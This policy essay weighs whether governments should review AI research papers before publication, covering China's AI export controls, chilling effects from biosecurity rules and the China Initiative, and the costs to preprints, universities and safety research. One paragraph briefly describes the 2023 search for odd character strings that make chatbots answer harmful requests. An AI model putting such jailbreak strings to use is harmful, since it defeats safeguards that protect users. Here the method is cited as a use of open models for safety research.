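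Open weights reveal less about how a company trained a model than a full account would. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases from several countries and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. But Chinese companies often publish technical reports with their models, and the DeepSeek papers show how detailed these can be.

China's government has been tightening its control over AI exports. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers models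 containing restricted technology when companies deploy them overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through an online interface.

Six days later, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The same account said that AI companies could keep commercialising their products as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). So far the process does not seem to have held back any models. But a government that registers open releases could later refuse some of them, and China may now be closer than the United States to routine state clearance of open models. An ordinary paper on training methods would probably still be published, since the proposal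 covers transferring and deploying technology.

China also restricts travel by people who know the methods. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad. In September the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. These rules make it harder for a foreign company to hire someone who knows an unpublished method, but they don't stop Chinese companies from publishing their methods.

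### When AI systems do the searching

AI systems that do research could make rediscovery much faster. A thousand copies of a model can do about 19 years of work in a week, and a laboratory can start them as soon as it suspects there is something to find. Castro notes that OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses independently, so if one company had stayed silent, the other would probably still have found such flaws.

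The companies have not revealed whether they found the same flaws or how far apart the discoveries were, and cryptography suits AI systems unusually well because a computer can often check quickly whether a proposed attack works. Their discoveries therefore don't show that a model will find every withheld idea again within days. A training method takes longer to check, particularly if its advantage appears only in large models. A thousand copies of a model could propose thousands of new optimizers in a week, but somebody would still need the chips to test them. Withheld mathematics will thus probably resurface sooner than a withheld training method.

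If a model made the discovery, the secret may last only until other people have an equally good model. Estimates for cyber abilities suggest that an open model would reach that level four to seven months after the closed one's release. Anyone with enough chips could then use it to repeat the search, whether or not the original paper had been withheld. For the flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026, counting from the announcement gives a date between April and July 2027, around the time the two companies expect to finish replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems. The wait will probably be longer, because the models that found the flaws had not been released, but many other organisations will also take longer than the two companies to switch.

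### What a few months are worth

Supporters of review can accept most of this and still favor it, arguing that a few months matter more when progress is fast. If methods improve sixfold a year, a follower who is four months behind needs about 1.8 times as much compute to train an equally good model. If progress is twice as fast, methods improve 36-fold a year, and the same follower needs 3.3 times as much.

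The argument that faster progress makes secrecy more valuable assumes that secrets last as long as before. AI systems that speed up research would presumably speed up rediscovery too. A secret that lasts six months when progress is sixfold a year protects a 2.4-fold advantage, and so does one that lasts three months when progress is 36-fold a year. If the life of a secret shrinks by the same factor as progress speeds up, secrecy gains no extra value. Nobody has measured which is changing more. The lag in Epoch AI's index grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, from about three months to four, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of review, but two measurements are too few to establish a trend.

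The argument for withholding a finding is strongest when someone has a definite use for the delay, as banks do when they are replacing a broken cipher. A longer lead in training methods helps only if the leading developers use the extra time for safety work.

To deal with foreign publication, supporters propose an agreement between the main countries, such as the one MIRI has drafted. In the illustrative table, removing half of the groups doubles the average life of a secret from six months to twelve. The benefit would be larger if the remaining groups were also the weakest. It would be smaller if banned work continued on clusters too small for inspectors to find, and such clusters would have been enough for many of the methods in Barnett's catalogue. China's new controls are meant to keep Chinese technology from rivals, so they do not amount to such an agreement, but the officials who register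 models and approve travel could help enforce one. The agreement would also have to include every country with a strong laboratory, because a single group can defeat it, as one in Paris ended Szilard's plan in 1939.

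## What review would cost universities, preprints and safety research

In the screening example, the agency objected to about 32 of the 10,000 papers it received each month. Review would also have a chilling effect, meaning that some people would give up lawful work because the rule was vague, slow or frightening. The university researcher might drop a project because she can't tell whether it counts as a general training method, because an answer could take months, or because a mistake on the form could lead to prosecution. If researchers dropped only 2 per cent of their papers, the field would lose 200 a month, about six times as many as the agency objected to. It would be impossible to tell how many of those 200 were dangerous, because nobody would have read them.

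A doctoral student on a visa is easier to frighten into dropping a project than a company with a legal department, and the company is more likely to be building a dangerous model. People who want AI progress to slow down may therefore not gain much from the dropped projects, even though many would be capabilities research.

### Chilling effects in other fields

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories had to register, their staff had to pass security checks, and anyone who possessed an agent without a legitimate purpose could go to prison for ten years. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) compares how many papers each million dollars of US funding produced before and after 2002. Morse had helped design the first version of the rules in the 1990s.

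| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 57% |
| A common bacterium not on the list | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Papers on the unlisted bacterium also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole fall. Biodefence funding rose enormously in those years, and new money often goes into buildings before it leads to papers. After 2002, more people published on anthrax and Ebola and more institutions worked together, though authors also left the field faster than before. Much of the extra cost probably came from secure laboratories and record-keeping, which AI researchers wouldn't need, so these figures are a poor guide to what review would cost them.

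The comparison with AI research works better for the criminal penalties. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student named Foral, who was told to clear out old specimens but kept some anthrax-infected tissue because he thought he was meant to save anything useful. Federal prosecutors charged him under the new law, although his dean said that graduate students learn to keep such things. An AI student could make a similar mistake by leaving unreviewed training code on a shared server.

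The 2014 pause on funding gain-of-function research shows how a narrow rule can spread to neighbouring work. It covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) gives 18 as the number of projects that might be affected and 12 months as the intended length of the process, which ended up taking 38 months. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* gives the final count as 21 paused studies, 10 of which later received funding through exemptions.

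HHS had also said that monitoring of circulating flu viruses should generally continue. But according to KBIA (2014), a Missouri radio station, Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told a government advisory committee that her stop-work order covered projects that included such monitoring. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes similar cases. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, apparently because somebody had misunderstood it. In 2017 police confiscated weakened bird-flu viruses from Seema Lakdawala's laboratory in Pittsburgh, and the FBI phoned her. She hired a lawyer and says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were harmless, but she now avoids such experiments.

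One coronavirus team told Undark about its experience with the later review system. The team applied for funding in February 2022, spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template, and was refused in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

These accounts come from people who were unhappy with the rules, and nobody seems to have counted how many virologists changed their plans. Still, the pause is probably the best comparison for AI review, because officials had to judge what an experiment might lead to. An AI agency would misjudge many more projects in the same way.

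### Scientists with ties to China

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed links to Chinese institutions. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Among all respondents, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that its likely biases exaggerate the harm.

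Of the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, a concern relevant to the design of any submission form. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to consider avoiding grants.

SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The number returning to China had already been growing for years, so the initiative wasn't the only cause. Song-Chun Zhu, who had run an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, was among those who left, and he went on to lead an AI institute at Peking University. If prepublication review drove away a few researchers like Zhu, it could help the foreign laboratories it was meant to slow down.

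Firmer evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health, which began its own investigations in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. Relative to the second group, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1 per cent fewer biomedical papers, and citations to their biomedical papers fell by 10.1 per cent. By July 2021 the known investigations covered 214 scientists, so most of those with Chinese ties had never been investigated. Some of the decline came from lost funding and students. The pandemic makes the later years harder to interpret, though the decline had begun in 2019.

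These investigations concerned researchers' foreign ties, while a review agency would examine their papers. The two would overlap if the agency enforced its rules through export law, which could limit what a researcher could tell a Chinese student. Students from China earned 17 per cent of US science and engineering doctorates in 2020.

Researchers can also react to a rule that doesn't apply to their papers. In early 2025, newspapers published lists of words that US agencies were using to flag grants for scrutiny, including "diversity" and "climate crisis". Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined 28,081 economics papers. At universities that relied heavily on federal money, the share using flagged words to discuss gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other US universities. The fall also occurred in papers that didn't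 acknowledge federal funding, and about half of it came from papers whose main question concerned those subjects. Total output did not fall noticeably more at these universities than at others. The number of AI papers might therefore hold steady even as researchers moved away from certain topics. The result is a little fragile, because the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers classified each economist by their own university instead of by the whole team's.

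### What a hold would do to preprints

Preprints make up only about 4 per cent of research articles across science, according to figures that Rohner and colleagues cite. AI researchers normally announce their results in preprints, so they would lose a practice that most biologists didn't have when biology's rules arrived.

A preprint lets other groups build on a result months before a conference publishes it, and its date shows who was first. It is also free to read, so a student in Dhaka can read about a new method on the same day as an engineer at Google. Posting early also exposes mistakes. In June 2023 a preprint reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test set drawn from MIT courses. Within days, three MIT students showed that some of the questions were unanswerable and that the scoring was faulty. If an agency had reviewed the paper in private, it would have had to find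 those errors itself.

The table estimates the effects of a hold on a doctoral student, a conference paper and a shared code project.

| Situation | 30-day hold | 90-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Student needs a paper online by 1 December for job applications | Must finish by 1 November | Must finish by 2 September |
| Chance that a foreign group publishes the student's method first | 8% | 22% |
| Chance that a finished paper misses the next big conference deadline | 25% | 75% |
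| Coding contest with 40 improvements, each held before the next one starts | 3.3 years of waiting | 9.9 years of waiting |
| The same contest, held only when the record has halved | 5 months of waiting | 15 months of waiting |

The student can begin another project during the hold, so four held papers need not add a year to a doctorate. But a student who finishes a paper in October under a 90-day rule has nothing new to show that hiring season, and the next one may be a year away. The chance that another group publishes first comes from the earlier model, in which ten groups would take an average of six months to find a method and half of them are abroad, where the hold doesn't apply. Few papers have that many competitors, so the usual risk is lower. A hash of the manuscript would help prove who was first, but employers might still prefer a paper they can read.

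The conference figures assume a major deadline every four months and a paper that could be finished at any time. An author could avoid the extra delay by submitting to the agency and the conference at the same time, as the NSA's voluntary scheme allowed. Conferences take several months to decide, so a 90-day hold would hardly delay formal publication. But the conference would send the manuscript to several anonymous referees before the agency had decided. Authors also add experiments in reply to referees, often within about a week, and the agency would have to review those too.

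Review would disrupt shared code projects most. A busy repository that receives 30 changes a day would have 900 waiting under a 30-day hold and 2,700 under a 90-day hold. Contributors could not see one another's latest work, so they would fix the same bugs twice and write incompatible changes. Most projects would probably move abroad or restrict development to a small private group.

### Who would bear the burden

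A frontier laboratory can use a new method internally on the day an employee invents it, so a hold on the paper would mean losing some prestige and perhaps annoying a researcher. The company can avoid even that by not submitting the paper. Academics need publications to get jobs, promotion and grants. Caputo praises rules based on training compute partly because they put the burden on large companies, which can best bear it. Reviewing papers would instead put most of the burden on universities.

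If the paperwork alone took authors five hours per submission, 10,000 submissions a month would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 310 full-time people. That is more than three times the agency's own staff in the starting case. A company could give this work to a compliance office, but at a small university the student who wrote the paper would usually have to do it.

Review would disrupt laboratories more if their funding depended on clearance. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) studied laboratories whose NIH grants lapsed while they waited for renewal. From three months before the delay to a year after it, they cut their spending by half, mostly by paying out less to employees. In the worst month the cut exceeded 90 per cent. This is a worst case, because holding a paper doesn't stop anyone's salary, but an agency could cause it by refusing to renew grants until it had cleared the last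 project's papers.

Review would also give academics a new reason to join companies. A researcher who wants to work on training methods could stay at a university and wait 90 days for outsiders to see a result, or take a better-paid company job where 200 colleagues could read it the same afternoon. Over time, a few companies would hold more of this knowledge.

Approval rules could widen the gap further. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the NSA's cryptography restrictions as cutting off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research while letting agency-approved researchers continue. The final terms are not public. Under such a system, a professor without approval could not repeat a published attack with the same tools or check a company's claim that a cipher was safe.

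A government could reduce some of these burdens by paying for the extra paperwork and extending a student's funding by the length of any hold. Companies that don't need to publish would still have their advantage.

### Safety research

Much safety research depends on openly released models, because studying what happens inside a model requires its weights, and frontier laboratories rarely give theirs to outsiders. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search for strings of odd characters that make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The search needed access to a model's internal calculations, but many of the strings they found also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. If review kept open models further behind the frontier, academics would be testing safety methods on systems less and less like the dangerous ones.

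Cheaper training also helps safety researchers, who often have to train dozens of small models to test one idea. If a method halves the cost, a group with a fixed budget can run twice as many experiments. An agency that held back the method would slow this work along with the capabilities research.

Whether publication does more good than harm depends on whether attackers or defenders can use the result faster. Computer-security researchers usually favour disclosing software flaws, because a company can then fix the flaw and send everyone an update. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same holds for their field. Publication helps attackers less if they would soon have found the result anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if many of them will work on a remedy, and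 if one exists and can spread quickly. A company can retrain a chatbot that is fooled by strange strings of text, but no update can stop people from believing convincing fake news.

Their test works well for cryptography. Castro notes that Anthropic researchers have used AI to study lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, which raised questions about the safety margins of some proposed systems. Most organisations have not yet switched to post-quantum encryption, so engineers who read the results now can choose stronger settings before they install anything. A working attack on a cipher already in use fails the test until users have replaced the cipher.

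The test is less helpful for a method like Muon. There is no particular attacker to guard against and no remedy to distribute, and the same paper helps both safety researchers and the developers they worry about. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other tools, and found that most existing studies had not measured this. An agency could similarly ask how much sooner anyone will build a dangerous model because of a paper. For a typical efficiency paper, the answer would be a few days at most.

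Exempting safety research would reduce the damage if officials could tell which work qualified, but biology again suggests they may struggle to. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examined gain-of-function studies alongside loss-of-function studies, which weaken a pathogen and can help develop vaccines. Scientists use the same procedures for both, often in a single study, so a rule against one would also affect the other. AI safety and capabilities researchers likewise use the same models, code and training methods.

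Policing the exemption would take a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 papers a month claim it and 50 of them don't deserve it. If the agency audits a quarter of the claims for 20 hours each, it needs 31 more reviewers, and even perfect auditors would catch only 12 or 13 of the 50. Heavy penalties would discourage false claims, but they would also frighten honest safety researchers whose work had an unexpected practical use. It would probably be better to let safety papers through after a short check and accept that some capabilities results will be published with them.

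### Opportunities for abuse

Officials who can hold dangerous papers can also use that power to delay embarrassing ones. Suppose a paper shows that a model the government uses to detect benefit fraud often accuses innocent people, and explains how to change the model's behaviour. An agency could plausibly call the paper sensitive, and a 90-day hold starting in mid-August would delay it until after a November election.

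The word lists of 2025 show how quickly a screening tool can be put to a new use. Most of the terms that Rohner and colleagues tracked had appeared in an October 2024 report by a Senate committee's minority party, which had no power to enforce them. After the election, National Science Foundation staff reportedly used a very similar list to examine active grants. By January 2026 the foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) warns that any area of computing can become vulnerable in this way, citing research on online misinformation as an example. A review agency for AI would give a future administration a working list of topics, a staff of readers and legal power over publication.

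Favouritism would be harder to notice. An agency might clear papers from a defence contractor in two days and hold a competitor's for the full period, and each decision could look reasonable on its own. Hiding authors' names from the first reviewers would help, although experts can often guess who wrote a paper. The agency could also publish its waiting times by type of employer without revealing anything about the papers.

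The queue of papers awaiting review would also be valuable to US intelligence agencies. Officials already decide case by case whether to disclose software flaws that the government finds or keep them for intelligence work. Compulsory review would also give the government access to other people's discoveries, and intelligence agencies would have a reason to ask for longer holds. Congress could forbid reviewers to share manuscripts with anyone who conducts intelligence operations, and let an independent inspector examine the access records.

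### What supporters can reply

Supporters can point out that most authors would hardly notice a well-run review. In the starting case, about 95 per cent of papers would leave the queue within a few days. Nuclear physicists have published freely on most of their subject since the 1940s, even though weapon designs remain secret, and research on anthrax and Ebola grew under the select-agent rules.

They can also cite evidence that researchers overestimate how much rules will hinder their work. After a research assistant died in a laboratory fire that began in December 2008, the University of California increased inspections and training and tightened its safety protocols. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) tracked 592 of the university's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. Laboratories that handled chemicals published about 3 per cent fewer papers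 than those that worked only with theory and computers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The laboratories that had used dangerous chemicals most cut back on flammable and unfamiliar ones without changing their overall research agenda. However, the safety rules did not restrict what chemists could publish, as prepublication review could.

Some of the research that review discourages may also have little value. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told Scientific American that experiments with enhanced viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". Some virologists strongly disagree, and NZ Herald reports that scientists learned from the contested bird-flu studies which mutations to look for in infected birds.

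The supporters' best argument is that an AI catastrophe would do so much harm that even a small reduction in its likelihood would justify review. Suppose review costs society $5 billion a year in delayed and abandoned research, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Review would be worth it if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. Someone who thinks the danger is real might expect review to achieve that easily. But the calculation assumes that review makes a catastrophe less likely. If review slowed safety research at universities more than it slowed frontier laboratories, it could make a catastrophe more likely, and a larger estimate of the harm would then strengthen the case against review.

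A funding agency could measure some of these effects by asking grant holders to volunteer for a trial, assigning half of them at random to a 30-day hold on publication, and comparing the groups after two years. It should record the number of papers, their topics, departures to companies or foreign universities, and how quickly outsiders found errors. If 10 per cent of papers concerned safety, detecting a fall to 7.5 per cent would take about 2,000 papers in each group, which is feasible for a large agency. Volunteers may be less nervous than people under a compulsory rule, so the trial might understate the effects of such a rule.

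The case for review would be stronger if the two groups chose similar topics and reviewers picked out papers that later proved important. It would be weaker if safety work shrank, or if authors in the hold group moved to companies. To test the reviewers fairly, the agency should record their predictions when the papers arrive and publish them a few years later, when other researchers can see which methods the developers adopted.
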